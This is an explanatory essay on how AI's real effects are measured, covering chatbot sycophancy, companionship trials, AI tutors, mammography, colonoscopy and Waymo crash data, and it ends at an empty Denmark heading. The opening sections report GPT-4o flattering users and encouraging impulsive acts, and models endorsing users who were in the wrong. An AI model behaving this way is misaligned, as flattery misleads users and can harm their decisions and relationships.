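On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also fuelled users' anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Part of the cause was how OpenAI had trained the model. The company has a model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had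 been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which some users got the update and others kept the old version. Those who tried the update seemed to like it. The results of OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because users had liked it.

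By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly because it controlled every copy of the product and the flattery was blatant. A slightly less flattering model might have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

The testers were right this time, but one case doesn't show that expert impressions are a better guide than measurement. Experts also approved of many medical treatments that trials later overturned. The A/B test missed the harm because it measured whether users liked the answers, and users liked the harmful ones.

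OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B results were good. When it introduced GPT-5 that August, it reported that sycophantic answers had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in a test designed to provoke them. Many users missed the old model's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored paying subscribers' access to GPT-4o.

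In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it would not detect harmful advice that people remain grateful for, as many patients were for bloodletting.

### How often developers' ideas work

Software companies run A/B tests because their developers are poor at predicting what will help. Ron Kohavi, who led Microsoft's work on online experiments, reported with two colleagues in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (2009) that only about a third of the ideas tested there improved the measure they targeted. Another third made no clear difference, and the rest made things worse, although teams had believed in all of these ideas enough to build them. Kohavi later put the success rate at 10% to 20% for products that engineers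 had already refined for years, such as the Bing search engine.

These base rates come mostly from small changes to established websites, so they may be too pessimistic about a much more capable AI model. They still give developers good reason to distrust their confidence in a new feature. But an A/B test only shows whether an idea improves the chosen measure. If that measure is approval, careful testing will make a company better at winning approval, whether or not its users benefit.

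### Flattering advice

Ordinary chatbots flatter people too. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

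Cheng and colleagues then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to endorse or criticise their behaviour. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the flattering version felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again. A company that chose between the two versions by user ratings would have picked the flattering one.

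Being less willing to apologise isn't always harmful. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in disputes where forum members had blamed them, but nobody had established who was at fault in the 800 real conflicts, so some of those people may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference could come from the critical version making people feel guiltier than they otherwise would have. Most of the measures were of intentions after a single conversation, and the researchers did not follow up to see who made amends.

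### Weeks with a chatbot

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied longer use in a trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two kinds of voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

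On average, participants became very slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to the chatbot, because everyone in the trial had one and the season could have caused both.

In a randomised trial, the people who used ChatGPT most were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. But participants chose how long to spend on it, so this finding is as open to confounding as one from a survey. The differences between the randomised groups were tiny. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people using voice scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than people using text, after adjustment for time spent.

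A British trial tested how much a chatbot's friendliness matters. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and friendship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults to one version each, and the adults talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

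In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cold versions more. A company that compared the versions for a single day would have greatly overestimated the warm ones' lasting advantage.

Yet people with a warm version became more attached to it. They scored about six points higher on sadness when conversations ended and on inclination to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The warm versions also slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect faded over the month.

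After four weeks, warmth made no detectable difference to emotional health or to loneliness and social connection. The trial was large enough to give a narrow confidence interval for emotional health, from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, which makes a substantial average benefit or harm unlikely over that period.

The trial compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so it could not show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial that came closer to testing this, in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, though a trial of that size could easily miss a small effect.

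In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. That group also saw more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. Their mood, broader well-being and working hours did not clearly change.

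Several limitations make the results less certain. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. Before the final survey, 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. This may be because the one-day group could earn only about $6 for giving up AI, while the two-week group could earn $80. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for the dropouts, but they could adjust only for differences they had measured.

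Zhao and colleagues also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. That excluded those who valued it most, the same problem that spoiled METR's second trial of programmers. The result is decent evidence of a small social harm to people who can easily do without AI. It doesn't measure AI's net effect, which also includes everything AI helped them do.

### Young people with AI friends

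In November 2026, Gallup published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that a third of them had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend were lonelier. Gallup's researchers warned that they could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, AI changes their social lives, or something else explains the link.

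A correlation between loneliness and friendship with an AI doesn't show whether the AI makes its users more or less lonely. Suppose lonely teenagers score 60 on a loneliness scale and other teenagers score 40, and only the lonely ones make friends with an AI. If the AI lowers their loneliness to 55, a survey will still show that AI users are 15 points lonelier than other teenagers. If it raises their loneliness to 65, the survey will show a gap of 25 points. Researchers would need to know how lonely the users were beforehand to tell whether the AI helped or harmed them.

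Following the same people over time helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and again about a year later. Lasting use of AI for companionship predicted lower well-being. But only 37% of the users answered the second survey, and an event such as a breakup could both make someone unhappy and lead them to talk to a chatbot more.

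The trials suggest that a few weeks of ordinary use is unlikely to make a typical adult much lonelier. They do not rule out harm to teenagers or harm that builds up over years. Like most drug trials, they are also too small to detect rare but severe harms. Families have sued chatbot companies after the deaths of young users.

### A chatbot designed as treatment

Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to treat mental illness, has produced better results. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) gave it to about half of 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and put the rest on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points among people with depression who used Therabot and by 2.6 points among those on the waiting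 list. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points, so the benefit had lasted.

People on the waiting list also improved, probably through regression to the mean. Without that comparison group, Therabot would have seemed responsible for the whole 6.1-point improvement. Even the 3.5-point difference between the groups may overstate its effect, because people on a waiting list know they are not being treated. A sham chatbot that offered friendly conversation without therapy would have been a stricter comparison.

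Several differences could explain why Therabot helped when the chatbots in the British trial did not. Its makers trained it on conversations that experts wrote using established therapy methods, and judged it by users' symptoms instead of how much they enjoyed it. Its users also had symptoms that could improve, whereas the British participants came from the general population. Staff watched the conversations for signs of danger, which would be expensive for a product with millions of users.

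### Better practice, worse exams

With AI tutors, the misleading measure is often how well pupils do while the tutor is helping them. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each session, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the pupils practised problems and then took an exam without any help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only their books and notes, or to also use either a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT or a version designed as a tutor.

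| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot designed as a tutor | 127% higher | No clear difference |

Pupils with the plain chatbot often just asked for the answer. The tutor used the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions to give hints without revealing the solution. Teachers had also given it the correct answers and common mistakes.

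The pupils could not tell how the chatbots had affected them. Those with the plain version did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. The tutor, often presented as the trial's success, largely prevented the harm, but it more than doubled practice scores without clearly improving exam results. A school that looked only at practice scores would have expected either product to help its pupils do much better.

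Anthropic found a similar loss among programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could have been due to chance. In a quiz afterwards, they scored 50%, compared with 67% for those without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code.

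Within the AI group, programmers who asked for explanations scored much higher than those who had the assistant do the work. This suggests a better way to use AI, but the evidence is weaker than for the main result because the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or able, and may have scored well anyway.

Both trials tested people soon after practice, so neither shows how much they remembered months later. An enthusiast could also object that unaided performance is itself a surrogate endpoint for people who will always have AI available. This may be true of some skills, as it is of long division, but it is less convincing when people need the skill to notice the AI's mistakes.

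### Tutors that helped

Other trials have found that students learn more with AI. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, studied 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in a well-taught class, with the topics assigned at random. The typical student learned about twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The tests came straight after the lessons, so the gain may not have lasted.

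Evidence of a more durable benefit comes from Nigeria. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot with guidance from teachers. Pupils randomly selected for the programme scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on the final test than those not selected, roughly enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. They also did better in their ordinary end-of-year exams, which covered more than the programme had taught.

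In Britain, the education company Eedi and Google tested an AI tutor called LearnLM with 165 secondary pupils. Human tutors checked its messages before pupils saw them. Pupils who had worked with LearnLM then solved 66% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for pupils taught by human tutors alone. This is a useful test because pupils had to apply what they had learned to something new, but in a trial this small the difference could be chance.

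The trials differ in what they compared the AI with. In Turkey, pupils in every group had the same teacher and practice time, so the exam measured only how much the chatbot helped or hindered practice. At Harvard, the tutor replaced a whole lesson and let students go at their own speed. In Nigeria, the other pupils had no after-school programme, so the gain includes the effect of extra hours with a teacher. The same hours without a chatbot might have helped nearly as much.

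The trials also differ in how much thinking they left to the student. Instructors wrote worked solutions for the Harvard tutor, which revealed them one step at a time. The Nigerian pupils used an ordinary chatbot that could have given them answers as freely as the unrestricted one in Turkey, but teachers set the tasks and supervised the sessions. A plain chatbot may therefore be safe when a teacher controls how pupils use it. Only the Turkish trial compared versions with and without safeguards. The version with safeguards both withheld solutions and had the correct answers, so the trial cannot show which of the two protected the pupils.

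## AI in breast screening and driverless cars

In breast screening and driving, researchers have measured AI's effects by counting cancers that screening missed and crashes that injured someone. These outcomes matter more directly to people than the test scores and questionnaire answers usually collected in trials of AI tutors and chatbots. AI did well on both measures. The evidence on screening comes from a large randomised trial. The evidence on driverless cars is less direct, because researchers have to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed on the same roads.

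### The Swedish screening trial

In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish trial used AI to give each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it. Lund University says the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single radiologist.

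In 2021 and 2022, chance assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results. The number of cancers found at screening comes from an earlier analysis of the same women, which Sánchez (2026) summarises in *Augmentation or erosion?*

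| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI helped radiologists find more cancers without causing more false alarms. It also cut their reading workload by 44% in both the interim and full trial results.

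### Cancers found and cancers missed

A screening programme can find more cancers without helping anyone, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead a woman to have surgery she did not need. The number of cancers found is therefore a surrogate endpoint that can improve while women end up worse off. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Doctors often find these because a woman has noticed symptoms, so they are more likely to be dangerous. If AI helps radiologists catch dangerous cancers earlier, the number of interval cancers should fall.

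The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, roughly 82 compared with 93. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be chance. But the study was designed to test only whether AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse than standard reading, and the result just met that standard. Since radiologists are in short supply, having AI do nearly half the reading work without missing many more cancers is a real benefit, even if it does not improve women's health.

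The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret, because overdiagnosed cancers count towards it too. For every 1,000 women, radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers at screening, but only 0.2 fewer appeared afterwards. The women had been assigned to the two groups at random, so the standard group probably had about 1.2 similar cancers per 1,000 women that nobody had yet found. Some would turn up at a later screening, meaning AI had helped to find them early, but others might never have caused any trouble. Researchers could learn more by following both groups through later screenings. The AI group should have fewer cancers in those rounds if AI mostly brings diagnoses forward, but its total should stay higher if AI mostly causes overdiagnosis.

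*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, argues that the extra cancers suggest a benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues' results give this some support, since sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for non-invasive ones, which are often harmless. But some small invasive cancers also grow slowly, so the types of cancer found are not enough to show whether finding them benefits patients.

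The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and one that did would have to be enormous. Even the large British trial of mammograms for women in their forties did not clearly show that screening prevented deaths, and a difference between two ways of reading the same mammograms would be much harder to detect.

The Swedish trial's results include the mistakes that AI causes as well as those it prevents. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' typical sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, presumably because the lack of a warning reassured them. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong, so the experiment does not measure how often this happens in practice. In the Swedish trial, dangerous cancers that radiologists missed for this reason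 should have appeared among the interval cancers, which did not increase.

The Swedish trial tested one AI system in one national programme. When Denmark and Germany introduced AI, detection rates were also higher with it, by 17% to 18%, although those studies were not randomised.

### Doctors' skills without the AI

The Swedish trial measured how well radiologists worked with AI, but not how well they would work if someone switched it off. The best-known evidence on that question comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't.

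In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported evidence that using AI may make doctors worse at finding adenomas without it. They studied colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

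The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the drop. For example, the mix of patients may have changed. In Norway, doctors found larger growths in 55% of patients having follow-up checks and 28% of those with symptoms. But at those rates, patients with symptoms would have to replace follow-up patients in nearly a quarter of all cases to lower the overall rate by six points. Budzyń and colleagues also found that a drop remained after they adjusted for the differences they had measured. It is reasonable to suspect that the doctors' unaided performance got worse, but one study of this kind cannot establish it.

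A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The rates for the seven less experienced doctors were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%.

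Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, so the loss might fade once doctors stop using AI altogether. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it. But the Norwegian trial had no comparison group either, and its less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

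AI could be worth using even if the Polish result is correct. Suppose it raises detection by 14 percentage points when doctors use it and lowers detection by six points when they don't. Doctors would then find adenomas in more patients overall if they used AI in more than 30% of colonoscopies. For doctors like the experienced Norwegians, whom AI did not help, any loss of skill would be a net harm.

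### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In an analysis of its own crash reports, Waymo found that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That is 82% fewer than the 3.77 it estimates human drivers would have had. Its cars also had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95% fewer than the estimated 58 for human drivers.

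Nobody randomly assigned trips to Waymo or to human drivers, so these results depend on how Waymo estimated the human crash rate. It took the number of vehicles in crashes from police records in the counties where it operates and divided that by official estimates of the miles people drove. It left out freeways because they have fewer crashes per mile than ordinary streets, the only roads its analysis covers. It also gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Busy districts have more crashes than quiet ones, so a county-wide average would make human drivers look safer than they are on the streets Waymo uses.

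Waymo also raised the human injury-crash rate by nearly half to account for unreported crashes. The company has to tell the federal government about any crash in which someone may have been hurt, but an estimated 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the injury-crash rate for Waymo's cars would be 74% below the human rate instead of 82%.

Critics can easily make a mistake in the other direction and overstate the danger of driverless cars. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and then collides with someone else's car has done no worse than either of them, but it will look twice as dangerous if a critic compares its one crash per 100 miles with their one per 200. To avoid this, Waymo counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes.

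The human rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Including them makes sense when judging whether Waymo's cars are safer than the driving already on those streets. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit to passengers who would otherwise take a taxi with a sober professional driver, but no public data exist to check this.

### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, used a different method, which did not involve estimating how many crashes human drivers leave unreported. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' reports of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for only 22% of the crashes.

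From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same urban areas, and Waymo had 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In San Francisco the overall reduction was only 35%. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

The two estimates for injury crashes, 81% and 82%, are close, which is encouraging because the methods have different weaknesses. Waymo had to estimate unreported human crashes, while Teoh and colleagues had to make subjective judgements from reports that often lacked detail. But both relied on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage.

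Another possible bias is that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are at risk in a crash. Nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes. Of the other 33 crashes, 15 caused an injury or might have done. At that rate, there would have been about 29 such crashes if all 64 cars had carried people. Even then, Waymo's rate would have been about 60% below the human rate. Having fewer people at risk is also a real benefit, unless the empty trips add enough traffic to cause more crashes.

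The IIHS study is too small to show whether Waymo prevents deaths. It found no fatal crashes, but human drivers would average only about one over the same distance, and about a third of the time they would have none by chance.

### Freeway closures and recalls

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several of the cars had entered a construction closure, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

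These incidents do not contradict the 82% figure. Waymo's comparison covers ordinary streets, not freeways, and it counts only crashes, so a car that enters a construction site without hitting anything does not affect the result. The comparison also leaves out spillovers in which a Waymo car may have contributed to a crash between other vehicles but was not hit itself.

Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, is quoted in Smart Cities Dive as wanting people to judge driverless cars on their record over millions of miles and not to overreact to one viral video. He is right that one incident is weak evidence of how safe the cars are on average, but it can reveal a danger that has not yet had time to affect the crash totals. This matters especially for driverless cars because a fault in shared software can affect the whole fleet at once.

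A dangerous fault needs fixing even if the cars are safer than human drivers overall. But taking the cars off every road could be an overcorrection, because if Waymo's estimates are right, people who drove themselves instead would have about three more injury crashes per million miles. California's restriction was narrower than a full ban, and a week later Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

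### What made measurement possible

Researchers could measure these effects because they had a clearly defined outcome, a comparison group and a very large number of cases. They needed that many because the outcomes were rare, with about 175 interval cancers among almost 106,000 women and about 180 injury crashes in 271 million miles of driving.

They also benefited from existing reporting duties. Swedish doctors have had to report new cancers to a national register since 1958. American police were recording crashes long before driverless cars existed. California has required companies testing these cars to report crashes since 2014, and the federal government has done so since 2021, mainly to find defects.

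Most medical AI has not been tested so thoroughly. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* (Rudzicz, 2026) cites a count in which only 19 of 4,609 papers on language models in clinical medicine were prospective randomised trials. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently tested it. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they had no good way to discover these error rates.

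Companies must report crashes involving their driverless cars, but no national rule requires them to report how many miles the cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Its former rival Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues had reports of Cruise's crashes, but without its mileage they could not calculate whether its cars had been safer than human drivers.

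## Measuring a whole technology: medical care and AI

Trials have shown that AI helps radiologists find more cancers and that a plain chatbot can leave pupils worse at mathematics, but nobody can add such results together to get the net effect of AI. Alan Garber, a physician at Stanford University, described the same difficulty with the antibiotic ampicillin in his reply to *Cut Medicine in Half* (2007), an essay by the economist Robin Hanson. Ampicillin saves the lives of people with meningitis, but it is of doubtful value for a child's ear infection, and for a cold it offers only a placebo effect and a risk of diarrhoea. Doctors often prescribe it for all three. A trial can show that ampicillin works against meningitis, but the drug's net effect also depends on how many people take it for colds.

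Measuring AI's total effect would require a trial of every common use and a count of how often people use AI for each. Researchers have tested only a few uses, which may not be typical of the rest. The total would also have to account for what AI replaces, since a person who asks a chatbot about chest pain might otherwise have called a doctor or done nothing. Even then, trials of users would not measure the effects on everyone else.

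Economists have studied medical care as a whole more directly, by comparing people who, by chance, got greater or lesser access to it through health insurance.

### Free care for randomly chosen families

Between 1971 and 1982 the research organisation RAND ran an experiment with more than 7,700 Americans under 65. RAND randomly assigned some families to free care and most of the others to plans under which they paid 25%, 50% or 95% of their medical bills (Brook, Keeler and colleagues, *The Health Insurance Experiment*, 2006). It capped each family's payments at a share of its income, up to $1,000 a year. Families took part for three to five years.

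People who had to pay used much less care. Those who paid 95% of their bills spent about 30% less than those with free care. Brook, Ware and Rogers (1983) studied 3,958 of the participants, aged 14 to 61, and found that those who paid a share saw a doctor about a third less often.

Brook, Ware and Rogers found that the extra care had no significant effect on eight measures of the average participant's health and health habits, and their confidence intervals ruled out all but a minimal effect. But free care improved the sight of people with poor vision and lowered blood pressure in people with low incomes and high blood pressure. The gains were concentrated among the poorest and sickest 6% of participants. Brook, Keeler and colleagues projected that free care would reduce deaths among people with high blood pressure by about 10%.

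### The value of care and the value of more care

Hanson concluded that the United States could halve its medical spending with little harm to health. He based this on RAND's results and on regional studies in which higher spending brought no clear gain. His argument concerns the marginal value of care, the benefit of a little more of it, which can be much lower than the average value of all care. Suppose a town's doctor treats 100 people a year for serious infections and saves ten of them. Care then becomes free, and 50 more people come with colds, which the doctor cannot cure. An experiment comparing free care with paid care would show 50% more treatment and no better health, but ten more people would die each year if the practice closed.

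David Cutler, a Harvard economist who replied to Hanson, agreed that the possible savings might approach half of spending. But he pointed out that deaths after heart attacks had fallen by three-quarters since the 1950s, and estimated that better treatment of heart disease alone had added three years to the life of an average 45-year-old. He also asked people whether they would accept $5,000 a year to go back to the medical care of 1975, and hardly anyone would. The heart-attack figures are much better evidence than these answers, because patients who trusted bloodletting would have turned down a similar offer.

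The example of the town doctor is too simple in one respect, because RAND's participants gave up useful visits as well as useless ones. In a typical year, 28% of adults with free care were treated for sudden illnesses that medicine treats very effectively, compared with 19% of those who paid. For conditions that treatment rarely helps, the shares were 11% and 7%. Hanson inferred that the extra care must have done about as much harm as good, and that even a crude cut in care would therefore be nearly harmless on average.

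The result has other possible explanations. Under every plan, care was free once a patient reached the payment limit. Seriously ill people would soon reach it, so the experiment probably changed their care much less than everyone else's. In *Response to Hanson On Health Care*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander adds that RAND measured outcomes such as obesity, for which doctors in the 1970s had no good drugs.

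Hanson and Alexander also disagree about the improvement in blood pressure. Hanson dismisses it because RAND looked at about 30 measures, and chance alone would make roughly one look this impressive. That is a fair objection to a single surprising result, but Alexander replies that a later analysis checked the finding in several ways and it held up. Doctors at the time could treat high blood pressure, so a real effect is more plausible here than it would be for obesity.

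RAND's experiment is good evidence that most insured people under 65 would have gained little from somewhat more care. It only weakly supports halving medical care, because it tested a smaller cut and left out older people. Hanson accepts that some medicine is better than none, and a book he co-wrote, quoted by Alexander, says this is "almost certainly" true.

### Oregon's insurance lottery

In 2008 Oregon had limited places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, so it drew about 30,000 names by lottery from a waiting list of almost 90,000. About two years later, *The Oregon Experiment* (Baicker, Taubman and colleagues, 2013) compared 6,387 people who had been drawn with 5,842 who had not.

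Many winners never applied or turned out not to qualify, so winning raised the chance of having Medicaid by only 24 percentage points. Baicker and colleagues therefore multiplied the differences between winners and losers by about four to estimate the effect of Medicaid itself:

| Outcome | Share of lottery losers | Change with Medicaid, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
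| Signs of depression | 30.0% | −9.2 (−16.7 to −1.6) |
| Medical costs above 30% of income | 5.5% | −4.5 (−8.3 to −0.7) |
| Taking diabetes medication | 6.4% | +5.4 (+1.4 to +9.5) |
| Blood sugar in the diabetic range | 5.1% | −0.9 (−4.4 to +2.6) |
| High blood pressure | 16.3% | −1.3 (−7.2 to +4.5) |
| High cholesterol | 14.1% | −2.4 (−7.8 to +2.9) |

Medicaid raised spending on care by about 35%, reduced depression and almost eliminated ruinous medical bills, but none of the measures of physical health clearly improved. In *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness*, Hanson notes that people's ratings of their own health rose mostly before they received any treatment. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from relief at being insured, which counts in favour of insurance but provides little evidence about medicine's effects.

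The physical results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Diabetes drugs typically lower a standard measure of blood sugar by one point. If an additional 5.4% of the group takes them, the group's average should fall by about 0.05 points. The confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.09 to a rise of 0.11, so the study could not rule out that the drugs worked as well as they do in trials. Because take-up was low, to detect the same effect Oregon's lottery needed about 17 times as many people as a trial in which every winner and no loser got Medicaid.

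### Letters from the tax agency

Deaths are so rare among working-age adults that an experiment has to be enormous to detect a change in them. The US tax agency ran one when it sent letters about health insurance to 3.9 million households that had paid a penalty for being uninsured. A budgeting accident left a randomly chosen group without letters, according to a news report quoted in *The accidental experiment that saved 700 lives*. In *Health Insurance and Mortality* (2021), Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin found that the letters led more people to get insurance over the next two years, and that fewer middle-aged people died.

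According to the news report, the letters prevented one death for every 1,648 people aged 45 to 64 who were sent one. At that rate, a group the size of Oregon's 6,387 lottery winners would have about four fewer deaths, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

Kaestner (2021), in *Mortality and Science*, argued that even the tax-agency experiment was too small. Few people got insurance because of a letter, so the insurance would have had to prevent an implausible share of deaths among them to produce the result. Studies that are too small tend to exaggerate the effects they find. Suppose a programme prevents ten deaths, but luck typically moves the count by ten in either direction. Only a difference of about 20 would be statistically significant, so any significant reduction in deaths would be at least double the true one. Goldin and his co-authors defended their finding in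 a published response.

*Saved by Medicaid* (Wyse and Meyer, 2025), a much larger but non-randomised study, found an effect in the same direction. It used the records of 37 million low-income adults to compare American states that expanded Medicaid at different times or not at all. The expansions raised enrolment by 12 percentage points and cut deaths in the whole group by 2.5%. If all the benefit went to the people who gained insurance, their risk of death fell by about 21% (2.5 ÷ 12). Other differences between the states could have affected the result, but Wyse and Meyer published their analysis plan beforehand, which made it harder to choose a favourable comparison.

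The results from the tax letters and the Medicaid expansions are consistent with RAND's. Everyone in RAND's experiment had insurance against large bills, and the researchers varied how much people paid themselves before insurance covered the rest. The later studies compared having insurance with having none. Together, the studies suggest that insuring people who have no coverage saves lives, while giving more care to people who already have plenty does little for their health.

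### Chatbots and pay in Denmark

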